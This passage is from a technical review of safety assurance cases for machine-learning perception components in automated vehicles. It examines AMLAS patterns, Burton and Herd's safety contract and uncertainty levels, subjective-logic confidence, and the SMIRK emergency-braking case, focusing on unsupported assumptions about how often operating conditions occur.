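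The images come from Germany, so to meet DR2, Paterson and colleagues say that developers must find and remove images with signs that do not apply in the UK. This satisfies DR2 as written, but the remaining images still show German roads, where traffic drives on the right and signs stand mostly on that side. Removing images may also exclude some busy junctions, if a stop sign there shares a frame with a sign used only in Germany. The 2021 guidance sets a higher standard in a medical example. Hawkins and colleagues say that developers who use data from US hospitals for a UK system should state how demographics, policies and equipment differ and what effect this has. By the same standard, the detector's developers would need to explain how the roads differ, as well as the signs.

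The completeness goal, G3.5, covers rain. Requirement DR5 calls for samples of every viable combination in the table of conditions. The developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. This supplies the missing samples, but the test results apply to real rain only if the detector makes as many errors in synthetic rain as in real rain. The 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues requires developers to identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that they do not matter for safety. The stop-sign example reports no comparison of synthetic and real rain, so its evidence falls short of this requirement. Because the example is an illustration and not a finished safety case, the omission does not show that AMLAS accepts synthetic rain without this check.

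### Equal numbers of signs and extra hard cases

The next data requirement, DR4, contradicts the distributional premise. Paterson and colleagues require an equal number of samples for each road sign in the Highway Code, the UK's official rules for road users. The developers find too few samples of warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so they merge these signs into one class. They also discard surplus samples of speed-restriction signs. Signs were evidently not equally common on the roads where the images came from, and the developers deliberately changed the proportions. Meeting the balance goal, G3.7, therefore introduces label shift into the data.

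Balancing the classes in training data helps because a model may not learn to recognise a class that is rare in the data. It can also make the data more like what the model will encounter in use. The 2021 guidance cites a model for acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from male patients, although hospitals would use it for women as well. Hawkins and colleagues argue that the developers should have specified a requirement for gender balance. Equal numbers of men and women are close to the population that a hospital treats, but drivers see some road signs far more often than others.

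In stage 4 the developers train many candidate models and compare them on internal test data. Goal G4.2 is the claim that the selected model meets its requirements on these data, which appear in the pattern as context C4.3. Several candidates may pass, so the developers choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. The choice depends on where the vehicle will drive. In a similar example with ten object classes, Hawkins and colleagues observe that the right trade-off may differ between rural and urban roads.

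Stage 5 uses separate verification data, which the developers do not see until they have released a model. The aim is to test models "to breaking point", as the 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues puts it. Paterson and colleagues say that the verification data need not be balanced or complete and will tend to over-represent cases likely to cause problems. For the detector, the verification team adds images of conditions at the extremes of the table and of combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. If real images are not available, the team alters existing ones.

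The text and the patterns are inconsistent about balance. Goal G3.1 covers the development, internal test and verification data, and G3.7 beneath it claims balance for the data generated. Anyone who follows the pattern literally has to claim that the verification data are balanced, even though the text allows them to be unbalanced.

Goal G5.9 claims that the test data are "sufficient to verify the intent" of each requirement "in the operating context". A document that justifies the verification data supplies the evidence. This claim differs from the distributional premise. A set of unusually foggy, dark and cluttered images may be very good for finding faults, and it can satisfy G5.9 because it does not resemble an ordinary day's driving.

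### Reading the test score as a failure rate

A developer might reply that hard tests are conservative, since a detector that passes on a set full of fog should do at least as well on the road. For missed signs, this argument is reasonable if the team chose cases that are hard for this detector and the detector makes as many errors in the test's fog as in real fog. Paterson and colleagues choose combinations known to challenge human drivers or earlier automated systems, which is a sensible guess, but a new model may fail on something else.

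The reply is weaker for average precision. Extra fog tends to lower the score, while extra stop signs raise it because correct reports then outnumber false ones by more. If a verification set has both, the detector could score higher or lower on it than on the road, and which one can't be determined from the score alone. It is equally hard to infer the operational miss rate from a failed test. The detector from the fog example would miss 11% of signs in a set where half the sign frames are foggy, although it stays within the 5% limit on roads with 10% fog.

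Developers can avoid the problem by reporting errors separately for each condition and type of sign, so that a reader can weight them by how often each combination occurs in use. *CUBICS* (2026) does this by giving separate guarantees about a component's failures in each situation and weighting the risk figure by context. AMLAS does not require such a breakdown in G5.3, the goal that holds the test result, although the 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues calls for evidence that shows coverage of the relevant conditions and their combinations.

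Even a correct rate per frame doesn't determine how often the detector misses a sign entirely. At 20 metres per second and 30 frames per second, a vehicle takes about 120 frames over the last 80 metres. A detector can meet SR1 with a rate of 95% by missing six scattered frames on each approach, which does little harm, or by missing one sign in 20 in all 120 frames and detecting the rest every time. The second pattern is plausible because fog or a branch in front of a sign affects neighbouring frames together. Paterson and colleagues note that the number of detections a vehicle needs per sign depends on the frame rate and the decision software, but SR1 averages over frames.

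Their fog test relies less on frequencies. It uses DeepCert, a tool that adds simulated fog of adjustable strength ε to the images. In an illustrative plot, mean average precision falls below 0.90 when ε exceeds 0.5. If fog in normal operation never exceeds that strength, the developers can argue that the robustness requirement holds without knowing how many days are foggy. They also need evidence that ε corresponds to real fog, and the formal guarantee covers only the images in the verification set. The 0.90 limit still depends on how common signs are in those images.

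### The deployment assumptions log

In stage 6, Paterson and colleagues ask developers to document the expected distribution separately for the first time, in a deployment assumptions log. The log covers the hardware, sensors and software libraries, as well as assumptions about the inputs the model is likely to receive in operation. They also require a plan for detecting when the component is outside its safe scope.

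Goal G6.2 in the pattern is the claim that any difference between the assumed and actual hardware or software does not compromise safety, and a deployment validation report supports it. In the example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights at lower precision, so the developers rerun the verification tests with that library. The pattern has no corresponding goal for differences between assumed and actual inputs. The log appears only as context, in C6.1, C6.3 and C6.5. An author can therefore record "10% of sign frames will be foggy" and cite the log without giving a source for the figure.

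The log is connected to operation through G6.4, the claim that the assurance process will ensure that violations of the assumptions "are acceptably managed". This means that if the distribution changes, somebody will notice and respond in time. The claim can be a good substitute for the premise that the distribution will stay the same, since nobody can guarantee next winter's weather, but it needs evidence about detection and response. The pattern's three solutions are the validation report, the integration test plan and the integration test results, and none of them supplies that evidence. Paterson and colleagues write that the log can serve as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct, but a list of assumptions cannot show that nobody left one out, and the diagram includes the log as context rather than evidence.

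They distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component's performance during use, so that the system can switch to another component or mode if the component falls short. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. In their example of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, deployment revealed that a correct positive result could come with an incomplete map of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had not identified.

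*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also describes monitoring as the way to keep design-time assumptions valid, and gives a central role to detecting inputs unlike those used in development. Such detection would help with snow if the test data had none, but not with a region where 40% of the sign frames are foggy, because each frame looks like frames in the test data and only their share has changed. To detect that change, a monitor has to count conditions over time.

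Paterson and colleagues present AMLAS as a method for one component and say developers should combine it with standards for the wider system. They leave open how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements, how to justify the desired properties of data from a safety perspective, and how to monitor whether requirements and verification evidence remain valid. Answers to the last two questions would give an author most of what they need to support the distributional premise.

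### Earlier versions of the argument

The environment description once had an assurance claim point. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (2020), Picardi, Paterson and colleagues drew a single goal with five context elements: the operating environment, the safety requirements, the model, the development data and the test data. They attached a claim point to each element and to the verification results, and argued that the case would lack clarity and completeness without the confidence arguments at these points.

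Their second pattern is for writing the confidence arguments. It is used to argue that certain activities ensure that an item has certain desirable properties. For data, these include relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Picardi and colleagues work through the pattern for the model but not for the environment. In one example for data, a system is intended for UK hospitals, which use four types of MRI machine, and the evidence is that the training set contains scans from all four. That evidence would be the same if one type produced 90% of the scans in hospitals and 5% of those in the training set.

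AMLAS keeps the claim point for the data and adds a full pattern of goals beneath it. The drawing omits the claim point for the environment description, although the data must be relevant to that description. An author can restore this claim point without changing the rest of the argument.

The 2021 guidance also changed the deployment pattern, replacing the assumptions log with an "erroneous behaviour log" of wrong inputs and outputs to expect. Hawkins and colleagues split the claim about operation into more parts. G6.8 claimed that the system's design includes enough monitoring to identify dangerous behaviour, and G6.9 claimed that the response would be acceptable. They also required key assumptions about the environment to be checked during operation. In their example, the assumption is that a pedestrian detector operates in daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control to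 the driver when it gets too dark.

These goals are more specific than G6.4, and a reviewer could more easily see what evidence was missing. However, the 2021 guidance addresses distributions only in a note explaining that statistical techniques can check whether inputs stay close to the training data. This is the wrong comparison for the stop-sign detector, because its training data have equal numbers of each sign and extra rain. A monitor that compared proportions would therefore raise an alarm under ordinary conditions. The log of 2025 provides a better reference, the distribution that the developers expect in operation, as long as they have estimated it.

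### Retraining after the data have shifted

When a monitor finds a shift, the developers may retrain the model on newer data. The safety case then describes a model no longer in use. Under current practice, the developers would repeat the whole of AMLAS, because small changes in the data can affect a learned model unpredictably. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes reusing the parts of the safety case that a change has not affected. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep some layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the others.

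The process begins during initial development. For each evidence, assumption, context and justification element in the finished argument, the team asks what change in the world would make the argument invalid, and builds a monitor for that change. For example, if a context element records that the training data for a speech recogniser consist of adult voices, Picardi and colleagues derive a monitor that recognises other voices. They thus treat context as a condition that operation must satisfy, which is to read it as a claim, the reading Graydon wanted to remove from the notation. The method gives authors a practical reason to write premises down, because the team can derive monitors only from written premises.

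As another example, suppose a safety case assumes that a vehicle encounters a certain class of object once every 10 hours, and a monitor counts the model's predictions of that class. The expected count over 100 hours is 10. If the monitor raises an alarm at 17 or more, and encounters are independent, it gives a false alarm in about 3% of 100-hour periods and detects a doubled rate in about 78%. One vehicle therefore needs weeks of driving to detect the change, though a fleet could pool its counts. Because the monitor counts predictions rather than objects, its expected count also stays the same if the objects become twice as common while fog makes the detector miss half of them.

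Picardi and colleagues recognise that shifts in images are hard to detect and that correct labels are often unavailable in use. They suggest indirect checks:

- A moisture sensor can estimate fog, and with it the detector's likely accuracy.
- Satellite positioning can expose a probable false report, such as a 30 mph sign on a motorway.
- Frequent emergency stops or handovers to the driver can show that something is wrong before an accident happens.

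The moisture sensor suits the fog example best because it does not depend on the detector and measures a condition that developers have already linked to the error rate.

A monitor's alarm starts the second stage, in which people assess how the change affects the safety case. They may decide to leave the model unchanged and restrict where the vehicles operate. If they choose to retrain, they plan the retraining and the new assurance work together, so that keeping part of the model fixed also limits the assurance work. In the third stage, the team retrains the model, repeats the affected parts of AMLAS and updates the monitors.

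Picardi and colleagues suggest that developers may not need new assurance work for historic data or for the fixed portions of the model. Reuse is reasonable for some claims about old data. If annotators labelled a German stop sign correctly, the label is still correct after the weather changes, unless the rule has changed too. But a shift in operation is direct evidence against the relevance claim, G3.4, that the old data represent current conditions, so that claim needs a new argument even if the images are unchanged. Developers also cannot reuse the old test results, because retraining some layers can change the output for any input. They would have to run the tests again, which takes much less work than collecting and labelling data.

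The proposal is at an early stage. Picardi and colleagues say they do not yet have a strategy for assuring part of a retrained model. There is also no guidance on whether a team that finds poor performance on one kind of input should gather new data, divide the class into finer labels or restrict the scope of the safety case.

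## The pedestrian recognition argument of Burton and Herd

At the last stage of AMLAS, developers log the expected distribution of inputs, but the pattern does not require evidence of it. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, instead include the distribution in their definition of an acceptably safe component. They apply their analysis to a deep neural network that recognises pedestrians for an automated vehicle.

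### The safety contract

Burton and Herd start from a "safety contract". Let I be the set of possible inputs and M the model. A(i) is true if input i meets the assumptions about the environment and the system. G(i, M(i)) is true if the model's output for that input meets the required guarantees. The contract is

for every i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For a pedestrian detector, A might require daylight and a clean lens, and G might require the detector to locate every pedestrian to within 20 centimetres. Burton (2022) gives an earlier form of the same equations in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* and notes that a guarantee can also limit the number of successive errors. Such a limit would rule out a detector that misses one of every 20 signs in all 120 frames, which the AMLAS requirement of 95% of frames allows.

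A single wrong output breaks the contract, so no realistic model can satisfy it. Burton and Herd therefore call a component acceptably safe if it meets its guarantees often enough:

[Σ P_ODD(i) over inputs where A(i) and G(i, M(i)) hold] / [Σ P_ODD(i) over inputs where A(i) holds] ≥ AC

P_ODD(i) is the probability of input i in the operational design domain, and AC is the acceptance criterion. The stop-sign detector in the fog example is allowed to miss up to 5% of signs, so AC is 0.95. The left-hand side is 0.962 in a region where 10% of the sign frames are foggy and 0.908 in a region where 40% are. The detector is therefore acceptably safe only in the first region, although M, A, G and AC are the same in both.

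The distribution cannot be part of A, because A is a yes-or-no test on a single input. For example, A can test whether a frame is foggy, but not whether 40% of frames are foggy.

Neither sum includes inputs that do not satisfy A. If A excludes snow, a detector that never finds anyone in snow can still meet the criterion. Burton acknowledges that developers need further arguments that the assumptions are valid and stay valid during operation, but does not address those arguments in the 2022 paper.

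Burton and Herd relate the probabilistic condition to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between decisions under risk, where the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, and decisions under uncertainty, where they are not. They want safety assurance to make decisions under risk possible wherever certainty cannot be achieved. A regulator who accepts a figure for P_ODD without evidence is deciding under uncertainty, even though the calculation looks like one under risk.

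### Counting every observation once

Burton and Herd accept that nobody can fully characterise P_ODD for a system as complex as an automated car. Developers can, however, measure a failure rate on the observations they have:

λ_M = #{j : A(j) holds and G(j, M(j)) fails} / #{j : A(j) holds}

Here j stands for a unique observation and # for the number of observations in the set. Because every observation counts once, λ_M estimates the probability of failure on the assumption that all inputs are equally likely. Burton and Herd say this assumption may not hold. If 1 − λ_M is at least AC, developers might infer that the true failure rate is low enough.

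Often they cannot check G directly either. They measure properties such as robustness to sensor noise, which they believe the model needs in order to meet its guarantees. Writing Prop for these properties, Burton and Herd express the whole inference as

#{j : A(j) and Prop(j, M(j)) hold} / #{j : A(j) holds} ≈ [Σ P_ODD(i) where A(i) and G(i, M(i)) hold] / [Σ P_ODD(i) where A(i) holds]

Burton and Herd call the lack of knowledge about the difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate the "assurance gap". The gap has two sources. The observations may occur in the wrong proportions, and the properties may not reliably indicate whether the guarantees hold. For example, a detector can be very robust to sensor noise and still miss people who are partly hidden by parked cars.

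Counting every observation once is harmless if the observations already occur in the right proportions. Developers who film ordinary drives get foggy frames as often as there is fog, so an unweighted count weights fog correctly. Removing duplicates makes little difference, because two camera frames are almost never identical. Counting every observation once becomes a problem when developers choose their inputs for another purpose, such as finding faults.

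Burton concludes that test inputs should reflect the expected distribution in the target domain. He also wants tests that can reveal failures, and recommends edge cases for this purpose. As with the hard cases in AMLAS, these aims conflict if developers use one test set and count every input equally. Keeping two test sets, or weighting the results, would resolve the conflict.

Burton also says that the distribution would not matter if every input were equally likely to cause a failure and developers had sampled enough inputs. He rejects this possibility as inconsistent with what is known about how machine-learning models fail.

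### Assumption A1 and the goals near it

In the GSN argument, the top goal G1 and the elements around it represent the safety contract. Two context elements, C1 and C2, define the component's function and its safety requirements, including the acceptable failure rate. Three assumptions complete the picture:

- A1 covers the operating environment, including the distribution and types of critical objects.
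- A2 covers the technical system around the component, such as the quality of the sensor readings.
- A3 leaves systematic faults and random hardware faults to a separate argument.

A1 thus combines the types of object, which belong in A(i), with their distribution, which belongs in P_ODD. If a reviewer finds an unlisted type, the developers have to extend the scope of the argument. If a listed type is more common than expected, the scope is still right but the failure rate is wrong.

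Below G1, the argument divides into sub-goals for the specification (G2), data (G3), design (G4), evaluation (G5) and operation (G6). Three of these sub-goals cover issues closely related to A1.

| Goal | Claim | Support that Burton and Herd propose |
|---|---|---|
| G2.1 | The input domain is defined well enough for complete requirements and data | Standard descriptions of the domain, known triggering conditions, field observations |
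| G3.1 | The datasets are suitable selections from the input space | Data selection policy, checks of balance, analysis of coverage |
| G6.1 | Technical measures detect and mitigate insufficiencies that remain or emerge in operation | Anomaly detection, fallback when the outputs are uncertain |

A triggering condition is something in the input that exposes a weakness of the model. The term comes from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise in road vehicles without any fault in the hardware or software.

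These goals add to A1. A1 describes the operating environment, and G3.1 is about whether the data match that description. To support G3.1, developers have to consider whether they collected their data in a different region from the one where the vehicles will drive. The AMLAS example with German images considered this only for the signs. Burton and Herd also ask for extra argument under G3.1 when developers use synthetic images, because these may not match the operating environment in appearance or proportions.

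The evidence proposed for G3.1 is largely about balance and coverage. A dataset with equal amounts of every kind of weather does well on both, regardless of how common each kind is in the region. G2.1 is about which inputs can occur, so a complete list of conditions satisfies it even without their frequencies. G6.1 helps after something has changed. None of the three goals is a claim that pedestrians, fog or darkness will be as common in operation as A1 assumes, so that part of the distributional premise remains an assumption.

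The field observations under G2.1 could supply the missing evidence, but their SupportedBy arrow leads only to G2.1 and from there to G1, not to A1. If the footage showed fog in 40% of frames while A1 assumed 10%, a reviewer would have to notice the contradiction unaided, and might not look for one because G2.1 inherits A1.

Burton and Herd recognise that A1 needs support. They apply the 2011 method of Hawkins and colleagues and treat the assumptions and context elements as assertions that need a confidence argument. They write that an error in these elements would undermine confidence in every claim under G2. That confidence depends on evidence "provided at the system level", so the component's developers have to get it from someone else. Hawkins and colleagues treated the only assumption in AMLAS the same way. This division of labour is sensible if the system engineers have counted pedestrians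 and foggy days. But if they expect the people who collected the images to have done the counting, nobody has checked A1, just as nobody checked the hazard list in Graydon's thought experiment.

### Dow's four levels

The confidence arguments must express how much uncertainty remains. For this, Burton and Herd use a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow, who distinguished uncertainty about an outcome from uncertainty about the knowledge used to judge it.

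| Level | What is uncertain | How it can be expressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outcomes that vary by chance | Variance |
| 2 | How strongly the available evidence supports the claim | Probabilities and confidence intervals |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | Subjective probabilities or evidence theory |
| 4 | The structure of the system and its environment | Ranking and qualitative judgement |

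Levels 1 and 2 concern the integrity of the evidence, and level 3 its validity. At level 4, reliable figures are no longer possible.

In Burton and Herd's example, developers measure robustness and report a confidence interval. If they have confidence only at levels 1 and 2, they know how precise the measurement is, but they have not shown that it is relevant to the claim. They also have not shown that the sampled inputs were drawn independently from the same distribution (i.i.d.), as the usual formula for the interval assumes.

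Suppose that the stop-sign detector misses 2,280 of the 60,000 test frames that contain a sign, or 3.8%. If the frames are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.6% to 4.0%, below the 5% limit. Now suppose that the frames come from 500 approaches of 120 frames each, and that the detector misses every frame in 19 approaches and none in the rest. The miss rate is still 3.8%, but there are only 500 independent trials, so the interval widens to roughly 2% to 6% and the test no longer shows that the detector meets its requirement.

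Correcting for dependence does not make the test data representative. Where 40% of the sign frames are foggy, the miss rate is 9.2%, which is outside both intervals.

Burton and Herd combine the levels with a scale of severity from the philosophers Richard Bradley and Mareile Drechsler, which runs from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to ignorance. They define a high-confidence argument as one whose assertions have only mild uncertainty at all four levels. This standard is hard to apply at level 4, because mild uncertainty requires enough information for a precise judgement, such as a correct probability, and Burton and Herd say that level 4 relies largely on qualitative judgement. The hierarchy is more useful as a checklist that reminds reviewers to ask where the frames came from when they see a narrow interval.

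### What counts as a pedestrian

Burton and Herd then apply the analysis to selected claims about the pedestrian detector. Four of the five rows in their table concern defining the input space or detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the development data.

| Claim and what is in doubt | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| G2.1, the evidence | Nobody fully understands what constitutes a pedestrian | Detect all obstacles, restrict the environment, collect observations in operation |
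| G4.3, the context | Out-of-distribution inputs are hard to define | As for G2.1 |
| G4.3, the evidence | The effectiveness of the detection is hard to measure | Dedicated tests, including synthetic and altered data |
| G4.3, the inference | The effect of such inputs on the failure rate is unclear | Safety analysis and targeted experiments |

G4.3 is the claim that measures in the system's architecture make up for the model's remaining weaknesses. One such measure is out-of-distribution detection, in which a monitor might reject unfamiliar images so that the vehicle can slow down.

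Developers must define which inputs are inside the distribution before they can say which are outside it. For pedestrians, this means deciding whether to include someone in a wheelchair, a child on a sledge or a worker carrying a sheet of plywood. A written definition covers the cases its writers thought of. Burton and Herd rate the uncertainty here as potentially severe, with possible ignorance of relevant characteristics at level 4. The monitor is supposed to protect the vehicle against gaps in the definition, but those gaps also make the monitor hard to test.

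The monitor's effectiveness is hard to measure for other reasons too. Out-of-distribution inputs are rare, and developers may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar image caused an error or whether the model would have failed anyway. Synthetic images can fill the test set, but a monitor that rejects 90% of them may reject a smaller share of real out-of-distribution images. Burton and Herd also question how much such inputs contribute to the failure rate, and want experiments to establish both how they affect the outputs and how often they occur. Since how often they occur is another frequency in operation, the question that A1 left open applies to these experiments too.

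A similar table in Burton's 2022 paper lists distributional shift as a cause of false detections. He gives no design-time measure against it and relies on out-of-distribution detection during operation. As in the AMLAS example, such a monitor would not respond if ordinary foggy frames became more common.

The 2023 table illustrates a method and is not a complete assessment. It has no rows for A1, G3.1 or G6.1, so it does not separately analyze A1, the assumption that specifies the distribution.

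### Restricting the environment and observing it

One remedy for G2.1 is to require the vehicle to detect every obstacle, human or not, which avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian. But the vehicle may then brake for a plastic bag, and other software has to work out which obstacles might step into the road.

A restriction on the environment can remove part of the distributional premise. If the stop-sign vehicles stay off the road in fog, the miss rate is 2% however often fog occurs. The operator then depends on a rule and a reliable way to detect fog, instead of a weather forecast for the life of the fleet. A vaguer rule, such as avoiding "severe" fog, leaves a mixture of clear and moderately foggy frames whose proportions still matter. Restrictions can also change the mix of remaining cases. Restricting vehicles to motorways, for example, leaves few pedestrians, but many of those are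 stranded motorists and road workers, who may be uncommon in a dataset from city streets.

The last remedy, observation, is part of a process with two loops. In the inner loop, developers collect data, train the model, evaluate it and analyse its failures until they have enough evidence for an assurance argument. The outer loop begins after deployment. If observations confirm the assumptions, the developers may be able to loosen the restrictions after repeating the assurance work. If observations contradict the assumptions, the operator may have to restrict the system further or withdraw it until there is a new argument.

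This lets developers begin with little knowledge of P_ODD, but the restrictions limit what they can learn. A fleet that stops for fog collects few foggy frames, so developers cannot use its record to show that driving in fog would be safe. They need those frames from another source, such as cameras in human-driven vehicles.

Burton and Herd conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if either the environment and task or the model's behaviour is well understood. If both are highly uncertain, they consider such an argument inconceivable with the methods available in 2023. A neural network that must recognise every pedestrian in open city traffic is at least close to the second case. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, return to the gaps between assurance for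 AI-based autonomous systems and for conventional safety-critical systems. They identify extensions to existing methods that, in combination, "may go some way to reducing" these gaps.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Burton and Herd left the numerical assessment of confidence to future work. Herd and Burton (2024) took it up in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, objecting that single figures such as accuracy or recall measure safety risk only partially and indirectly. They turned to subjective logic, a form of probabilistic logic that represents missing knowledge separately from evidence against a claim. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) used it to evaluate safety requirements, and Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) used it to formalise safety contracts in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to whole GSN diagrams in *Towards a compositional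 semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*.

An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to one: belief that the claim is true (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability assigned to the claim before there is any evidence, often 0.5. With r pieces of evidence for the claim, s against it and a constant W, usually 2,

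b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

Eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones give the opinion (0.8, 0, 0.2). With no evidence at all, the opinion is (0, 0, 1).

In an example from Herd and colleagues, solution Sn2 supports goal G6. Their opinion of the evidence is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which gives belief, disbelief and uncertainty in that order. For the goal, they choose (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the evidence holds and (0, 1, 0) if it does not, so the goal fails whenever the evidence fails. Belief in G6 is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, disbelief stays at 0.1, and the remaining 0.14 is uncertainty. They repeat such steps up the diagram and arrive at (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) for the top goal.

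The value of u for a test result depends on the amount of evidence, not its source. Entering the 57,720 detections and 2,280 misses from the stop-sign test as independent evidence gives a u of about 0.00003, which is falsely precise in the same way as the narrow confidence interval. Any doubt about whether the test data represent operation has to be expressed in the opinion about the arrow or in an assumption.

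### Assumptions with a number attached

Herd and colleagues assign opinions to goals, evidence and assumptions, because these are propositions that can be true or false, but not to context elements. Graydon would presumably agree, since he wanted context only to define terms. But if an author puts the distributional premise in a context element, the calculation leaves it out, and the calculated confidence in the top goal will be the same whether the premise is well supported or a guess.

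There are two ways to treat an assumption A attached to a goal G. In the conditional interpretation, the author reports confidence in "G, given A", and this condition stays with every goal higher up. In the unconditional interpretation, the author forms an opinion about G itself by combining three opinions: one about A, one about G if A is true, and one about G if A is false. The author must then not apply A again further up, because that would reduce confidence twice for the same doubt.

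The example has an assumption, also labelled A1, on its top goal. The opinion (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) is conditional on it. Herd and colleagues give the same three numbers for the unconditional opinion, which amounts to believing A1 completely. They then vary the opinion about A1 and graph how confidence in the goal falls with confidence in the assumption. If the opinion about A1 is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the goal fails whenever A1 is false, belief in the goal falls to 0.6 × 0.74, or about 0.44. The third case in the comparison is labelled "full uncertainty", but its values, (0, 1, 0), represent total disbelief. These differ for a distributional premise, since an author with no weather records has no evidence about the share of fog, whereas records of 40% fog would be evidence against an assumed 10%.

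Treating the goal as false whenever the assumption is false can be too strict. An argument might assume that 10% of sign frames are foggy when the true share is 15%. The assumption is then false, but the detector misses only 4.7% of signs and still meets its requirement. "At most one sign frame in six is foggy" would be a better assumption, because the detector stops meeting its requirement at about that share.

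Herd and colleagues also warn that several of their operators require independent evidence, which metrics computed on the same dataset do not provide. Two tests with eight favourable results each would give (0.89, 0, 0.11) if they were combined as independent evidence. If both tests used the same images from dry roads, the second would reduce the uncertainty without adding any information about rain. Herd and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners' main concern about quantitative confidence methods was the extra effort, along with a lack of guidance.

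*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same logic to arguments whose validity may change during operation. It cites UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, under which an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on objective data. On a strict reading, an argument that depends on an unsupported claim about the distribution would be invalid, even if the claim is labelled as an assumption.

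None of these calculations produces the opinion about the assumption. Herd and colleagues suggest counting cases where data exist and asking experts where they do not, but their paper does not detail how to elicit expert opinions. An author with neither data nor experts can honestly enter only (0, 0, 1) for the distributional premise. If the goal depends on the premise as strictly as in their example, belief in the goal is zero.

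## Three applied arguments: emergency braking, wildfire alerts and general-purpose AI

The arguments for the stop-sign detector and for Burton and Herd's pedestrian detector are illustrations. Two other teams have filled in the AMLAS patterns for models they trained and tested themselves, one for a car's emergency brake and one for a satellite that reports wildfires. They published enough test counts for a reader to work out how far the results depend on the mix of inputs. The third argument, for general-purpose AI models, is an outline.

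### A pedestrian brake in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians. They did not develop AMLAS, but they invited its developers to give the project a workshop. SMIRK runs only in the driving simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC.

When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and simple rules filter out physical impossibilities, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the object passes every check. The design has to control two hazards, which are missing a pedestrian and braking for something else ("ghost braking").

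The top goal, G1.1, is that the component meets its safety requirements in the operational design domain (ODD). A context element holds the description of the ODD, which Borg and colleagues kept deliberately small:

- a single-lane asphalt road through open green fields, with no other traffic
- a speed of at most 70 km/h
- at most one pedestrian, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h
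- clear daytime weather with the sun overhead

The only assumption element, A1.1, is the standard AMLAS assumption that the safety requirements are correct. Borg and colleagues cite their hazard analysis to support it.

Scripts generated all the data. Eight human figures each appear in 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928, and five geometric shapes appear in another 100. A figure either walks along the road or crosses it at one of four speeds and seven angles, starting at one of ten distances between 10 and 100 metres from the car. Each combination occurs once per figure. The images and annotations take up about 185 GB.

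Goals G3.4 and G3.5 are the claims that these data are relevant and complete. Borg and colleagues support them with code reviews, manual inspection of a sample, and automated checks that pedestrians appear at all the required distances and positions. This is good evidence of coverage, but it doesn't show how often each scenario occurs on real roads. The scripts contain as many scenarios with a pedestrian crossing at 4 metres per second as at 1 metre per second. No goal, context or assumption element contains the claim that real pedestrians behave in these proportions, so this part of the distributional premise is unstated.

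The justification element for the choice of data requirements cites an analysis of the people and objects that can appear in the simulator. Borg and colleagues used this analysis instead of traffic observations and accident statistics. The possible pedestrians are therefore limited to those in the simulator's catalogue, where all the children are boys and all the road workers are men.

### The proportions of pedestrians

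For the balance goal, G3.7, Borg and colleagues did compare the mix of pedestrians in their data with Swedish accident statistics. The last column of the table follows from how they divided the data.

| | Population | Accidents | Fatal accidents | All SMIRK data | Verification data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% | about 33% |
| Men, 20 and over | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% | about 33% |
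| Women, 20 and over | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% | about 33% |

The emergency braking dataset was designed to resemble fatal accidents, and the share of women was then raised to reduce a possible gender bias. The AMLAS stop-sign example has no such comparison with figures from outside the dataset, so G3.7 is closer to a supported claim about proportions in the emergency braking argument.

Fatal accidents are a debatable reference, however. The system brakes before anyone knows whether a collision will be fatal, so its detection rate in use depends on everyone who steps in front of a car. The figures for all accidents are probably a better guide to who those people are. Weighting by deaths makes sense if the aim is to estimate how many deaths the system would prevent. Neither column is specific to country roads.

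The match also holds only for the combined data, which no test used in full. Because the simulated scenes vary so little, Borg and colleagues kept each human figure in one dataset only. They put three figures in the development data and two in the internal test data, which contain no children. The verification data have a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker in equal numbers. Separating the figures was a sensible way to test whether the model recognises people it has not seen, but it means that the reported failure rates come from data with different proportions from those that support G3.7.

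### Unfamiliar inputs and the construction worker

An independent team tested the model on 208,884 verification images, 97% of which contained a pedestrian.

| Requirement | Limit | Neural network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
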